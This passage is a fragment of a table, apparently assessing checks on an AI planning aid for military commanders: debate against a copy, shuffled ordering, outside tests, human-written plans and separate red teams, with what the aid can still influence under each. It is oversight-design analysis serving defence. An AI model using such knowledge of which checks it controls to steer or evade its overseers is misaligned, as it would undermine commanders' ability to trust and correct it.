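| Scores under the commander's own weights | Yes, if it supplies the figures | Accurate facts and forecasts | Every total |
| Structured analysis that the aid fills in | Yes | A full set of explanations and evidence | Which rows and columns exist |
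| Debate against a copy of the aid | Yes | The copy trying to win | Which faults come up |
| Random order | No, if a separate program shuffles last | The shuffling program | Descriptions and scores |
| Tests that someone else chooses and runs | Partly | Outside test cases and results | Its behaviour outside the tests |
| Contingency plans written by people | No | Officers' earlier work | Whether the plans look feasible today |
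| Separate planning cell or red team | No, if it has its own reports | Other people's ideas and information | How the plans compare, if the aid scores them |
| Generator with separate data | No | Another system, which may share blind spots | How the plans compare, if the aid scores them |
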